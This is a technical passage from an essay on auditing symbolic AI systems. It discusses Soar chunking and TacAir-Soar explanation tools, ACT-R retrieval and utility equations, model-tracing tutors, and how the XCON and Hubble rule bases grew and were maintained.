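When an agent's work in a substate produces a result, Soar can learn a new rule from it through a process called chunking. Soar traces back from the result through the rules that led to it and collects the facts they used from outside the substate. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. The next time the same facts hold, the new rule applies immediately, so the agent doesn't reach the impasse.

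The documentation for Soar's *explain* command, which lets people explore how an agent learned a rule, includes a real trace from an agent that moves blocks with a gripper. The agent has decided to pick up block B3, but its gripper is raised, empty and above something other than B3. No rule can carry out "pick up" directly, so Soar opens a substate, where five rules act.

| Rule firing | What the rule does |
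|---|---|
| 27 | Links the substate to the main state, which holds the facts about the blocks and the gripper |
| 28 | Names the substate "pick up" |
| 29 | Records B3 as the block to pick up |
| 30 | Proposes moving the gripper above B3, because B3 is clear and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else |
| 31 | Sends the gripper the command to move above B3 |

Soar compresses these five firings into one rule with fourteen conditions and two actions. Roughly, if the agent has chosen to pick up a clear block, and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else, the rule sends the gripper to that block without a separate step to propose the move.

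The trace makes it easy to find the causes of this decision. An auditor can type the number of any firing and see its conditions, the facts that satisfied them, and the earlier firing that produced each fact. If the gripper had gone to the wrong block, the auditor could use the trace to check whether firing 29 recorded the wrong block or a later rule changed the destination. Predicting what the agent will do is harder, because the auditor can tell from a rule when it will make a proposal, but not whether the agent will choose a different one. The auditor also can't tell from this trace what the agent would do if it were already holding a block.

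Chunking makes it harder to re-check an agent, because the agent adds rules after the auditor has read the original ones. In *Behavior Bounding*, Wallace (2009) notes that learned knowledge is likely to be much harder to validate, since no one can document it or answer questions about it. Laird writes that a recent redesign of chunking ensures that each new rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. But if that reasoning relied on a mistaken rule, the new rule preserves the mistake, and a programmer who corrects the original rule still has to deal with the new one.

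A learned rule also leaves out the steps that justified it, much as the physicians behind MYCIN did. Unlike people, though, Soar can keep a record of those steps. Recording is off by default, but if someone switches it on before the agent learns a rule, the *explain* command can later display every firing that contributed to that rule. According to the Soar documentation, learned rules have become far harder to understand because the current version of chunking performs such a complex analysis, and the command is meant to remedy this.

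### A simulated pilot with 4,500 rules

The blocks agent is a teaching example, but TacAir-Soar was a working system that flew simulated military aircraft in training exercises, in place of pilots who were unavailable. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began developing it in 1992. By 1997 it had more than 4,500 rules and 400 operators, according to *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition* (Jones and Laird, 1997). That is about eleven times as many rules as MYCIN had in 1980. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and Nielsen, 1998) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the Synthetic Theater of War 1997 (STOW), a military exercise that ran continuously for 48 hours.

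The developers tested the program by placing it in various combat situations while military experts watched. The experts could see the aircraft manoeuvre and use weapons, and could follow the radio messages, but they had no access to the program's reasoning. They judged its behaviour correct if it fitted a plausible plan that a human expert might carry out. Jones and Laird recognised that a program can pass this test without reasoning as a person does.

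Jones and Laird argued on other grounds that TacAir-Soar did model a pilot's reasoning. It received roughly the information that a pilot gets from cockpit instruments, radio and the view outside, acted through similar controls, and had to decide under the same time pressure. Its goals formed a hierarchy because the military experts and manuals described missions that way. Jones and Laird were also surprised to find that each change they made for efficiency seemed to make the program more psychologically plausible. These constraints rule out many unrealistic designs, but reasoning unlike a pilot's could still satisfy them. The program also skipped much of what a pilot does. For example, it received its altitude as a number instead of reading a dial.

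In *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison describe three ways the developers validated TacAir-Soar. They linked its rules to the documentation, military doctrine and interviews that supported them. They provided a way to inspect an agent's decision-making while it ran. They also asked experts to judge the results.

The links recorded where rules came from, which MYCIN did not do. An auditor who doubted a rule about when to fire could find out whether it came from official doctrine or from one pilot's account. But the source may be wrong. Wallace argues that interviews with experts usually produce a sound outline of a task, with the right goals and subgoals, but are highly prone to error in the details. The experts have to describe something they normally just do, and the engineers have to turn that description into instructions for a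 field they may not know well. So a rule can match the interview perfectly and still differ from what the pilot does in the air.

In two 1998 exercises, TacAir-Soar flew alongside people in flight simulators. In the first, RoadRunner, it flew more than 200 sorties in five days. A human pilot who had become separated from the flight leader mistakenly joined a TacAir-Soar aircraft and followed it for some distance before an exercise controller intervened. Nielsen and colleagues count this as evidence that the program was hard to tell from a human. But it was one mistake in the confusion of a simulated battle, and it concerns only how the aircraft flew.

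An incident in the other exercise, Coyote, shows why observers also needed to know an agent's reasons. A human pilot leading a TacAir-Soar wingman had given it imprecise orders, and it had flown out of sight. When the pilot told it to turn to heading 270, the wingman asked for authentication and kept to its course, because its procedure required it to verify unknown orders. It turned as soon as the pilot gave the right code. To anyone watching only its path on a map, it would have appeared to ignore the first order to turn.

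After these exercises, the experts asked for a better view of what went into the agent's decisions. They could already inspect its inputs, but a radar reading of another aircraft's position didn't show whether the agent believed the aircraft was a threat. In response, the developers built the Situational Awareness Panel, a graphical display of how the agent understood its situation and what it decided based on that understanding. The program's rules already made its reasoning explicit, and people could already inspect its decisions at run time, but these experts had needed more than that to judge it.

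### Removing facts to find the reasons

Pilots usually explain their decisions in a debriefing after a mission. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) described a system called Debrief that let TacAir-Soar do something similar. A user selected a sentence from the mission summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and asked for the reason.

Debrief did not look up the rules behind the decision. It found the reason by experiment:

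1. It recalled the contents of working memory at the time of the decision.
2. It reran the decision in a copy of that situation, disconnected from the flight simulator, to check that the agent made the same choice.
3. It removed one feature of the situation and reran the decision. If the agent now chose differently, the feature had mattered.
4. If the feature was something complex, such as another aircraft, it tested each of that thing's properties in the same way.

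Debrief needed seven such simulations of altered situations to explain the decision to use weapons. Two established that the other aircraft mattered, and five identified which facts about it mattered, including that it was known to be hostile, that the agent had already chosen a path to intercept it, and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that the agent might have flown closer in a slightly different situation. When the user asked why the rules of engagement allowed an attack, Debrief answered that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that electronic equipment had identified it, and that a friendly radar plane had confirmed the identification.

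More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical TacAir-Soar run. Johnson thought users would gain little from a list of those firings, because it would contain too many programming details and too little about air combat. Debrief reduced the list to a few facts that a pilot would recognise. There was also good evidence that those facts caused the agent's decision, because the decision changed when Debrief changed the facts. The same kind of test separated the faithful explanation from the merely plausible one in the vaccine example.

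Debrief had to experiment partly because a Soar agent cannot read its own rules. A programmer can open the files and read them all, but the agent can only run them. Soar's designers kept this limit deliberately, to reflect the difficulty people have in examining their own memory processes. MYCIN had no such limit, so its explanation facility could translate rule 343 into English. Soar's resemblance to human thought removed this easy way of producing explanations. Johnson wrote that examining the rules Debrief learned during its simulations would have been useful, but he did not consider the limit a serious problem because Debrief could still use those rules to recognise which features of a situation mattered. An auditor who wanted to correct a fault would still need to know which rule to change, and Debrief did not provide that.

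Debrief could also miss a reason when the agent made a choice because something was absent, since chunking cannot always trace back through a condition that tests for absence. The vaccine program makes this kind of choice when it accepts a box whose logger has died. Soar programmers can avoid the problem by storing an explicit value such as "unknown", but they have to think of it in advance. Debrief's test also removes features one at a time, so if either of two facts would have been enough to justify an attack, it can overlook both, because removing just one changes nothing.

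An outside auditor would also depend on the builders' choices. The builders had to specify which parts of working memory Debrief should record and which decisions it should be able to explain. Debrief could not report the influence of anything they left out.

Johnson tried Debrief with fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve, who found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent and gaining confidence in it. He does not say how many pilots took part or measure whether they found more errors. The pilots often wanted to question statements in the explanations, so he added a way to ask why the agent believed something. They cared little about Debrief's awkward English as long as they could understand how the agent was thinking.

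### Right actions for wrong reasons

Soar Technology, which developed TacAir-Soar for military use, later tested whether explanations helped people detect errors. Its Situational Awareness Panel was built on VISTA, a toolkit for displaying what an agent perceives and what goals it is pursuing. *Explaining Agent Behavior* (Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, 2006) describes a version that added explanations. A user could click on a goal and ask why the agent was pursuing it, what else it might have done, and why it was not doing that.

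Taylor and colleagues built a separate program to explain the agent's behaviour, because they considered Debrief too closely tied to the agent and it had hindered the agent's performance. The new program reconstructed the agent's reasons from a log of its behaviour and other information, including notes on the agent's design. This made it easier to use with other kinds of agent, but, as Taylor and colleagues recognised, its explanations were less directly based on the agent's actual workings. If a programmer changed the agent's rules without updating the design notes, the program could give a reason that no longer applied. Swartout had warned of the same problem with explanations that programmers type beside their code. Debrief was less exposed to it because it reran the agent's own rules.

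The study's twelve participants were six software testers and six knowledge engineers, who build such agents. Three people from each group used the full panel with explanations, and the other three used a reduced version that resembled an ordinary simulator display. All twelve read a description of how a pilot should intercept an enemy aircraft, then watched recordings of three scenarios. In one, the agent behaved correctly, in another it selected the wrong missile, and in the third it began the interception earlier than its rules of engagement allowed.

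When a faulty decision led to obviously faulty flying, most participants noticed the error with either display. The full panel helped more when the agent did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reason. Most of its users detected errors more consistently across the scenarios. They also described the agent's reasoning better and gave more accurate times and distances.

Auditors have good reason to look for errors of this kind, because tests can miss them. A simulated pilot might attack aircraft because they are close, when it should wait for someone to confirm that they are hostile. It will pass every test in which the close aircraft happen to be hostile, and those tests won't show that it would also attack a friendly one.

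The study is too small to settle how much the explanations helped. With three people in each cell, one unusually careful participant could change the result, and Taylor and colleagues report no statistical tests. No experienced pilots were available, and the company was evaluating its own product. The two displays also differed in more than their explanations. For example, only the full panel gave the enemy's range and bearing, which may be why its users were more accurate about distances. All the participants could also compare what they saw with a written description of correct behaviour. Wallace considers a complete description impractical or impossible to obtain for agents that imitate human experts.

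### What users wanted to know

*Designs for explaining intelligent agents* (Haynes, Cohen and Ritter, 2009) examines the questions people ask when they work with these agents. It presents reusable designs for answering questions about what an agent's parts are, how the agent works, and how to use it. *An architectural overlay* (Ritter and Haynes, 2006) summarises an earlier study of experts and novices using the Situational Awareness Panel, which displayed an agent's situation and goals. The main lesson was that this display was not enough, and users needed a better description of the agent's procedural knowledge (its knowledge of how to do things), which in Soar is in the rules.

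These findings influenced the design of Herbal, a programming language with its own editor. A programmer describes an agent's operators and situations in Herbal and can record the reason for each design decision. Herbal generates the Soar rules and uses the recorded reasons in its explanations. For a simple blocks-world model, the generated Soar code was about eight times as long as the Herbal code, so the programmer works with far less text.

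Herbal is less ambitious than XPLAIN, which derived a program's steps from medical facts and general principles. In Herbal the programmer supplies the reason for a rule, and the rule runs the same even if the reason is wrong. But the programmer records the reason when making the decision, which is when it is easiest to recall. By 2006 more than 60 people had learned Herbal, though the models they built had only 10 to 100 rules. Ritter and Haynes thought Herbal could handle larger models but called this an open question. TacAir-Soar was at least 45 times the size of any model they had tried.

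### Comparing an agent with an expert

All these tools depend on someone noticing when an agent's reason is bad. Ordinarily, an expert and a developer would watch the agent through many scenarios, most of them without mistakes. *Behavior Bounding* (Wallace and Laird, 2003) proposed a method by which a computer could do much of the work of comparing the agent's behavior with the expert's, and Wallace later tested it in detail.

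The method starts with recordings of an expert performing a task. Each recording lists the situation, the person's goals and the actions taken. A program uses these recordings to build a tree that shows which smaller goals and actions belong to each larger goal and in what order they occur. For example, an expert flying to a waypoint (a set point on the route) might set the altitude, compute the heading and then set the heading. After one recording, the tree requires all three actions in that order. If the expert reverses the first two in another recording, the program stops requiring that order for them. If the expert chooses an altitude of 30,000 in one recording and 20,000 in another, the program accepts any altitude in between. The program then builds a tree for the agent and reports where the agent goes outside the expert's limits.

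Such a tree is much easier to read than thousands of rules, but it can permit things the expert would never do. In one of Wallace's tests, the expert sometimes pursued goal A, then B, then A again, and at other times only A, then B. The tree had only one place for A, and A had occurred both before and after B, so the program dropped any rule about their order. It then didn't detect when a faulty agent got the order wrong.

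That failure came in one of seven sets of tests on a simple object-finding task. In the other six, the method did at least as well as direct comparison of the recordings. In a more realistic simulation of urban combat, it detected no errors in two of six sets. In the other four, only about one in five of the differences it reported was real. Many of the false alarms came from goals that the agent pursued whenever an opportunity arose, which did not fit neatly into a tree. When Wallace excluded these goals, the share of reported differences that were real rose to about one in three.

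Wallace also tested whether the reports helped people. Five members of a Soar research group, each with at least six months' experience programming in Soar, looked for two faults in an agent of 78 rules. He had created each fault by adding or removing a single rule. The participants used the report for one fault and their usual tools for the other. They identified the fault significantly faster with the report, but then took about the same time to fix it either way. Wallace had chosen faults that he expected to suit his method, so the size of the advantage may not be typical. Still, even experienced programmers who could read every rule of a small agent were slowed down by having to work out how its behaviour had gone wrong.

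Wallace had a similar difficulty when he prepared the earlier tests. He created faulty agents by corrupting part of a correct agent's knowledge, so he knew exactly how their rules differed. He could often predict the general kind of error from the rules, such as an omitted action, but in many cases he could not work out its exact form until he examined recordings of the agent running. An outside auditor trying to predict a new decision would start with less information than he had.

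Testing can't cover every situation, so Wallace also proposed in *S-Assess* that validation techniques be used to monitor and constrain agents while they are in use. This would help make an agent a bounded system in Conjecture's sense. Its limits would come from recordings of its behaviour rather than from a reading of its rules, so they would be only as good as those recordings.

When the expert is a human pilot, those recordings can capture the pilot's actions but not the goals behind them, so the pilot has to state the goals aloud during the task or immediately afterwards. Wallace avoided this problem in his experiments by using a correct Soar agent as the expert. With a real pilot, the method could reveal where the pilot's actions differ from what the pilot said in an earlier interview, but it would still rely on the pilot's own account of what each action was for.

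## What do ACT-R models show an auditor?

ACT-R imposes stricter human limits on a program than Soar does. A model has room for only a few items and runs one rule at a time. John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed ACT-R mainly to explain human behaviour. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, call it the most widely used architecture in psychology, with about 1,000 publications. If small, human-sized steps make a system easier to follow, ACT-R models should show that benefit.

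### One item per buffer, one rule at a time

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes ACT-R as a set of modules with separate jobs, such as handling vision, controlling the hands and storing facts. Each module passes its results to the rest of the system through a buffer, which holds a single item. The visual buffer holds the object the model is looking at, and the retrieval buffer holds the fact it has just recalled. Production rules can respond only to what is in the buffers. In each cycle, which represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought, one rule acts and can change a buffer or send a request to a module.

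A model of a radar operator gives an example of the trace this produces. In the task, a simplified version of a job on US Navy ships, the operator identifies aircraft on a screen by clicking on them and pressing function keys. Sixteen people practised it for two days, and the model received the same 13 instructions in stilted English. The table follows the model the first time it has to save an entry after pressing F9.

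| What the model does | Rules used | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Presses F9 and recalls the next instruction, "select save" | 3 | 150 |
| Recalls that selecting a key starts with finding it on the menu | 3 | 150 |
| Tries to recall where "save" is, fails, and recalls how to search the menu | 3 | 518 |
| Looks at the lower left of the screen | 3 | 150 |
| Reads the first menu item, recognises "save" and recalls the instruction to press its key | 5 | 620 |

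An auditor can account for every millisecond. Most of the third step, for instance, is the 368 milliseconds the memory search takes to fail. The auditor can also see everything the next rule could respond to, because it is all in a handful of buffers.

But the model needs 17 rules to get from one key to the next. At one rule every 50 milliseconds, a six-minute session could involve up to 7,200 rule firings. The auditor can understand any one of these steps and still lose track of what they do together. Johnson expected users to have the same problem with the 6,000 rule firings in a TacAir-Soar run.

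*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) points out another drawback of the small buffers. ACT-R models have to put intermediate results into long-term memory and retrieve them later, whereas a Soar agent can keep them in working memory. Much of what an ACT-R model is working on is therefore outside the buffers at any given moment. For real-world uses, developers relax the human limit by adding buffers designed for the task, such as extra ones for processing language.

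Practice shortens the trace. The model eventually went straight from the command to the key, and the time between the two keypresses fell from 1.738 to 0.3 seconds. ACT-R can merge two rules that act in succession, a form of learning called production compilation. Anderson and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has memorised pairs such as "vanilla" and 7. At first, one rule requests the number paired with the word on the screen, and another types it. After compilation, a single rule types 7 when the word is "vanilla".

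ACT-R has to create such a rule repeatedly before the rule competes with the originals, so one odd episode is less likely to have a lasting effect than in Soar. But, as in Soar, a learned rule can persist after a correction. If someone changed the stored pair to "vanilla" and 8, the model could keep typing 7.

### Why one fact comes back and another does not

People write ACT-R's rules and facts in readable symbols, but which ones the model uses depends on numbers. Suppose an ACT-R model of a pharmacist checks vaccine deliveries. One rule requests the temperature limit from memory. Another rejects the box if its highest reading is above the retrieved limit, and a third accepts it otherwise. Memory contains two limits, 8 °C for ordinary boxes and 25 °C for certified ones, and the request matches both. An ordinary box arrives with a highest reading of 11 °C.

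The model recalls whichever matching fact has the higher activation at that moment. Activation starts from a base level, B, that depends on past uses of the fact:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Each t is the number of seconds since one use, and d is the rate of decay, which modellers usually set at 0.5. With that value, a use 100 seconds ago contributes 1/√100, or 0.1. If the model used the 8 °C limit 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago, and the 25 °C limit 50 and 60 seconds ago, their base levels are:

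- 8 °C limit: ln(0.316 + 0.100 + 0.032) = −0.80
- 25 °C limit: ln(0.141 + 0.129) = −1.31

ACT-R then adds random noise to each activation because human recall varies. If the noise has a spread, s, of 0.25, the model retrieves the 8 °C limit about four times in five. Otherwise, it retrieves 25 °C and accepts the spoiled box.

An auditor can work out these odds without running the model, but the calculation needs care. Stocco and colleagues use a convenient formula for the chance of recalling the first of two facts, which with the signs written correctly is:

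P = e^(A₁/s) / (e^(A₁/s) + e^(A₂/s))

A₁ and A₂ are the activations before noise. The formula gives 88% here, but the figure is 80% if each fact has its own noise. An auditor who relied on the formula would expect 12 wrong acceptances per hundred such boxes, while a model with separate noise would make 20.

The model may also recall nothing. ACT-R has a retrieval threshold, τ, and the chance that a fact's activation exceeds it is:

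P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

With a threshold of −1, the activation of the 8 °C limit would exceed the threshold 69% of the time and that of the 25 °C limit 23% of the time. Neither would exceed it on about one request in four, and the three rules don't cover that case.

Context changes the odds as well. Each item in the current goal passes activation to the facts associated with it, and the more facts it is associated with, the less each one receives:

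A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …

W is an item's share of attention, which is ½ if the goal contains two items. S is the strength of the association, typically about 2 − ln(number of associated facts). Suppose the next box is certified, so the goal contains "vaccine" and "certified". "Vaccine" raises the activation of both limits equally. "Certified" has only one associated fact, the 25 °C limit, and adds ½ × 2 = 1 to that limit's activation. The 25 °C limit's activation is now 0.5 higher than the other's, so the model retrieves it about four times in five.

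These equations describe some human behaviour well. In one experiment, people spent ten days practising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". They took longer to recognise a sentence if they had learned three facts about the person or place instead of one. ACT-R predicts that the time to recall a fact is F × e^(−A), where F is a scaling factor. Anderson and colleagues adjusted only two numbers to fit the recognition times, and the predictions correlated with the results at 0.986. The base-level equation also has a rationale, since how often and how recently something has come up is a good guide to whether a person will need it again.

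Although that is a reason to favour familiar facts in general, it doesn't justify judging this box by the 25 °C limit. The trace of the wrong decision would clearly show that the model requested a limit, received 25, compared it with 11 and accepted the box. A faithful explanation of why it received 25 would be that the noise happened to favour that fact. An auditor who read the rules closely might notice that the request should specify the type of box, but four out of five traces would end in the right decision and show no sign of the problem.

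The odds also change over time, even if nobody changes the model. If it uses neither limit for the next 1,000 seconds, the 8 °C limit's lead in activation shrinks from 0.50 to 0.31, and its chance of being retrieved falls from 80% to about 70%. An auditor would need to know the history of every relevant fact and the time of the decision to predict how the model would treat the next box.

### Why one rule beats another

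When several rules match, ACT-R uses the one with the highest utility, again after adding noise. The model learns utilities from rewards. After each reward, ACT-R updates the rules that have acted since the last one:

new U = U + α(R − Δt − U)

R is the reward, Δt is the time between the rule's action and the reward, and α is the learning rate, 0.2 by default. If a rule with a utility of 0 acts two seconds before a reward of 10, its utility rises to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the same thing happens again, it rises to 2.88. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains that utility separates whether a rule applies from whether it is desirable.

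Anderson and colleagues modelled an experiment in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up. One button lit up 90% of the time. The model, which used an older utility equation, had one rule for each button, so anyone reading the rules would learn only that it might choose either. With enough experience, it would choose the better button about 86% of the time, and that figure comes entirely from the learned numbers.

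Models with the same rules can also behave like different people if their numerical settings differ. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (Liu and Demberg, 2026) examines how people interpret a redundant remark, such as hearing that Mary went to a restaurant and "ate there". Some people take it literally, while others infer that Mary doesn't usually eat at restaurants. The model gives every reader the same strategies but varies how long a reader keeps looking for an interpretation and how promising each strategy seems at the start.

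Laird describes a "wall" in both ACT-R and Soar that prevents the agent's own rules from accessing activations and utilities. An auditor can read these numbers from outside, but an explanation the agent built from its working memory would omit them.

The auditor also has to know which version of ACT-R the modellers used. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), an outsider's guide, says that no single text defines the architecture completely and that important parts change from source to source without explanation. For example, the decay rate, d, is constant in one source the guide compares, but in others it depends on the time between uses of a fact, or on how active the fact was at its previous use.

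### Does the model reason as people do?

An auditor who knew every rule and number in an ACT-R model could establish what the model does, but would still not know whether people reach their answers in the same way. Behaviour alone may not reveal the mechanism that produces it, a difficulty psychologists call the identifiability problem. A claim that the model emulates human reasoning therefore needs a separate audit.

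Stocco and colleagues fitted two ACT-R models to one volunteer's guesses in a card game. The volunteer guessed 64 times whether a hidden number was above or below 5, winning or losing money each time unless the number was 5. The first model recalls an earlier guess, repeats it if it won, and otherwise switches. The volunteer's guesses were about 6,000 times as probable under this model as under coin-tossing. The second model has one rule for each choice, and the rules' utilities rise and fall with the winnings. It doesn't recall earlier guesses. The volunteer's guesses were about 255 times as probable under the second model as under the first.

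A researcher who had tried only the first model would have had impressive evidence for an account that now looks wrong. The second may be wrong too, since it has outperformed only one serious rival. The difference would matter to anyone trying to correct the behaviour, because deleting a misleading memory would change the first model but not the second.

A model can match summary figures and still fit poorly. For another volunteer, the memory model came close to the overall rate at which the person repeated a guess, but its best fit to the individual guesses was slightly worse than coin-tossing. Group averages can also mislead. Stocco and colleagues cite a comparison of three models of how people parse sentences, in which one model fitted the group best although another consistently fitted the individuals better.

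In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argue that a close fit to data should not by itself increase confidence in a theory with adjustable numbers, because the theory might have fitted any plausible result equally well. They recommend identifying which results the theory rules out, then checking whether the data firmly agree with the theory and whether other plausible results would have contradicted it.

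ACT-R models are more flexible than their number of adjustable parameters suggests, because the modeller also chooses the rules and facts. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is a kind of parameter that researchers don't usually count. The values of the adjustable parameters can also be ambiguous. In one of Stocco and colleagues' examples, the best value for a parameter that controls how the spacing of practice affects forgetting was 0.87, but it fell to 0.04 when they took account of typical human forgetting rates.

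A stronger test is to predict behaviour that the modeller has not used to adjust the model. Anderson, in *Methodologies for studying human knowledge*, maintained that researchers can discover the steps of a mental procedure only by studying how behaviour varies across tasks. The radar model came fairly close to predicting behaviour without adjustment. Its developers kept most parameters at their usual values, estimated only two from the data, and let the model derive its rules from the instructions. But the human participants had followed the same instructions, so some of the resemblance came from those instructions. Liu and Demberg set each simulated reader's persistence from the corresponding participant's score on a separate reasoning test, which improved the model's predictions.

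More data won't necessarily identify the right mechanism. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used 20 neural networks to generate millions of artificial judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. A standard method identified the network that had produced each set less than 80% of the time. Neural networks fitted to human judgements are very different from ACT-R models, but an auditor could run the same check on any method that a company offered as proof of human-like reasoning. If the method can't identify the right model when the answer is known, there is little reason to trust its results on people.

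### Tutors that follow a student's steps

ACT-R's approach has worked best in cognitive tutors, programs that teach skills such as solving equations. A tutor contains production rules for the task, and for each step the student takes, it searches for a sequence of rules that would produce that step. *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (2012) explains this method, known as model tracing. Some of the rules are deliberately wrong so that the tutor can recognise common mistakes.

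Suppose a student has to solve 3x + 6 = 18. A simple tutor might treat four possible next steps as follows:

| Student writes | Rule that produces it | Tutor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 3x = 12 | Subtract 6 from both sides | Correct |
| x + 2 = 6 | Divide every term by 3 | Correct |
| x + 6 = 6 | Faulty rule: divide only some of the terms | Explains that the 6 on the left must be divided too |
| 3x = 13 | None | Marks the step wrong or gives no verdict |

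When the tutor finds a match, it assumes the student reasoned as the rule describes, though the student may have copied 3x = 12 from a neighbour. But the tutor has much better evidence than a researcher studying guesses about cards, because the student has been taught a procedure and writes down the intermediate steps. The tutor also updates its model to match each step before predicting the next, so an unexpected choice doesn't make every later prediction wrong.

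*Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2018), a historical survey, reports that cognitive tutors have produced impressive learning gains in a variety of subjects. This is good evidence that the tutors help students, but weaker evidence that they diagnose students' reasoning correctly, because immediate feedback and extra practice could account for some of the gains.

According to the same survey, schools and companies have not widely adopted these tutors, and building one requires a team of professionals to study how students approach the task, design an interface that captures their steps, and write the rules. *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (2024) likewise says that programming the interface and rules takes a lot of time and expertise.

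Another kind of tutor, which is easier to build, compares the student's steps with solutions that an author has demonstrated in advance. *Applying Cognitive Tutoring in the use of Bioinformatics Tools* (2018) describes a trade-off between the two kinds, with ease of authoring on one side and flexibility on the other. *AI2T* (2024) presents a way to get the flexibility without programming, by having an author teach a learning program interactively. An auditor would then have to check what the program had learned, with no programmer to explain why each rule was there.

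*AI2T* describes rule-based tutors as particularly useful for procedures with several steps and some freedom in how to solve them, mostly in science and mathematics. In these subjects, the people writing the rules can analyse the task thoroughly and specify which steps are valid. For less well-defined tasks, it may be impossible to write suitable rules, according to the survey. Even in algebra, the tutor recognises only the solutions that its rules can produce. A student who finds a valid method that the rule writers overlooked may get the same response as one who makes an unfamiliar mistake, because the tutor has no rule for either.

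## What happened to inspection as the systems grew?

An auditor can follow five rule firings in a Soar agent that moves blocks, or three uses of WHY in a MYCIN consultation. A program of several thousand rules that programmers change every day is much harder to follow. As a program grows, it may take too long to run, its builders may be unable to write rules fast enough, or nobody may have time to check them. Only the last problem is directly about auditing, but solving the other two can make it worse, because anything that makes rules quicker to write leaves an auditor with more of them, and some ways of making a program faster also make it longer.

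### Configuring computers at Digital

The Digital Equipment Corporation gave customers so much choice of parts that most of the computer systems it sold were one of a kind. For each order, someone had to work out whether any parts were missing and where everything should go. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for this job. In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on a rule-based program, R1, which Digital came to call XCON. It completed each order by adding or substituting parts, then drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together.

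*Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) paraphrases one of XCON's rules, which applies when XCON is assigning a power supply. If a certain kind of module is in a cabinet at a known position, the cabinet has room for a power supply, none is available, and the voltage and frequency are known, XCON finds a suitable power supply and adds it to the order. Anyone who assembles computers could read that rule and say whether it was sensible.

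| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | A prototype configures simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | It handles more complex orders |
| June 1980 | 500 | McDermott's group has rewritten it in a newer rule language, OPS5 |
| December 1980 | 850 | It can also plan floor layouts and meet customers' special requirements |
| 1987 | 6,200 | It draws on a database of about 20,000 parts |

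*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) gives figures for all three limits. The average order took about 2.5 minutes of processor time at the end of 1979 and about 15 minutes a year later, because orders had become more complex, XCON had to process some of them twice, and Digital had moved it to a slower machine. Digital wanted the time below two minutes. Timing studies suggested that a faster version of the OPS5 interpreter would reduce it to about 1.5 minutes, so Digital could solve this problem without changing XCON's rules.

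Writing the rules was also manageable at first. The prototype took three person-months, and XCON was ready for regular use after less than a person-year. New staff became proficient in OPS5 in about three months and could then correct and extend the program themselves.

To check XCON, Digital gave it 50 recent orders and asked six experts to examine the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. That is about 58 hours, or nearly 350 hours of expert time if all six examined every order. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and were extremely impressed.

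The experts had checked XCON's configurations for 50 orders without checking its rules, and 50 orders turned out to be too few. People at Digital expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon. Instead, between May and December 1980, users filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders it processed. Wrong or missing configuration rules accounted for roughly two-fifths of the reports. The rest came from errors in the parts database or the input, and from users who thought a correct configuration was wrong. If each report described one problem, wrong or missing rules affected about one order in six.

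McDermott's group cut XCON from 750 rules to 500. They removed about 150 by cutting repetition, replacing several specific rules with a general one, and simplifying the program's strategies. They removed another 100 that tested whether XCON had finished a subtask, because it had never needed the tests. An auditor who read the 750-rule version would have spent a third of the time on rules the program could do without. McDermott thought people had to build such programs piece by piece, since experts recalled what they knew only when they saw a mistake. But he found that this made the rules convoluted and harder to understand, and he expected XCON would need rewriting again.

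### Twelve changed rules a day

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but staff found it increasingly difficult to change.

Half of 6,200 is 3,100 changed rules a year, or about 12 each working day. The 6,200 rules make about 19 million pairs. If someone compared each changed rule with every other rule and spent ten seconds on each comparison, checking one day's changes would take more than 200 hours.

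Nobody has to do this, because most pairs of rules cannot affect each other. The hard part is finding the pairs that can. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) addresses this problem in another OPS5 program, which turned astronomers' observing plans into detailed instructions for scheduling the telescope. Eight months after the program went into service, its main developer handed it to a colleague who had little experience with it.

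OPS5 rules affect each other through working memory, where any rule can add, delete or change an item. One of the Hubble rules looks for two exposures that the telescope could make in parallel and records the pair as a candidate for merging. Another rule deletes that record if the first exposure is only for locating a target. Neither rule refers to the other, but any rule that uses the record depends on both.

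Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed drawing an arrow from one rule to another whenever an action of the first could produce something that fits a condition of the second. The number of arrows divided by n², where n is the number of rules, measures how closely the rules are coupled. There can be at most n² arrows, because arrows can run in both directions and a rule can affect itself. For XCON, that maximum would be about 38 million.

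Even a very low score could leave many rules to check. Suppose, for illustration, that each XCON rule had arrows to 20 others. The score would be about 0.3%, but a day's 12 changes could still directly affect about 240 rules, and each of those could affect 20 more.

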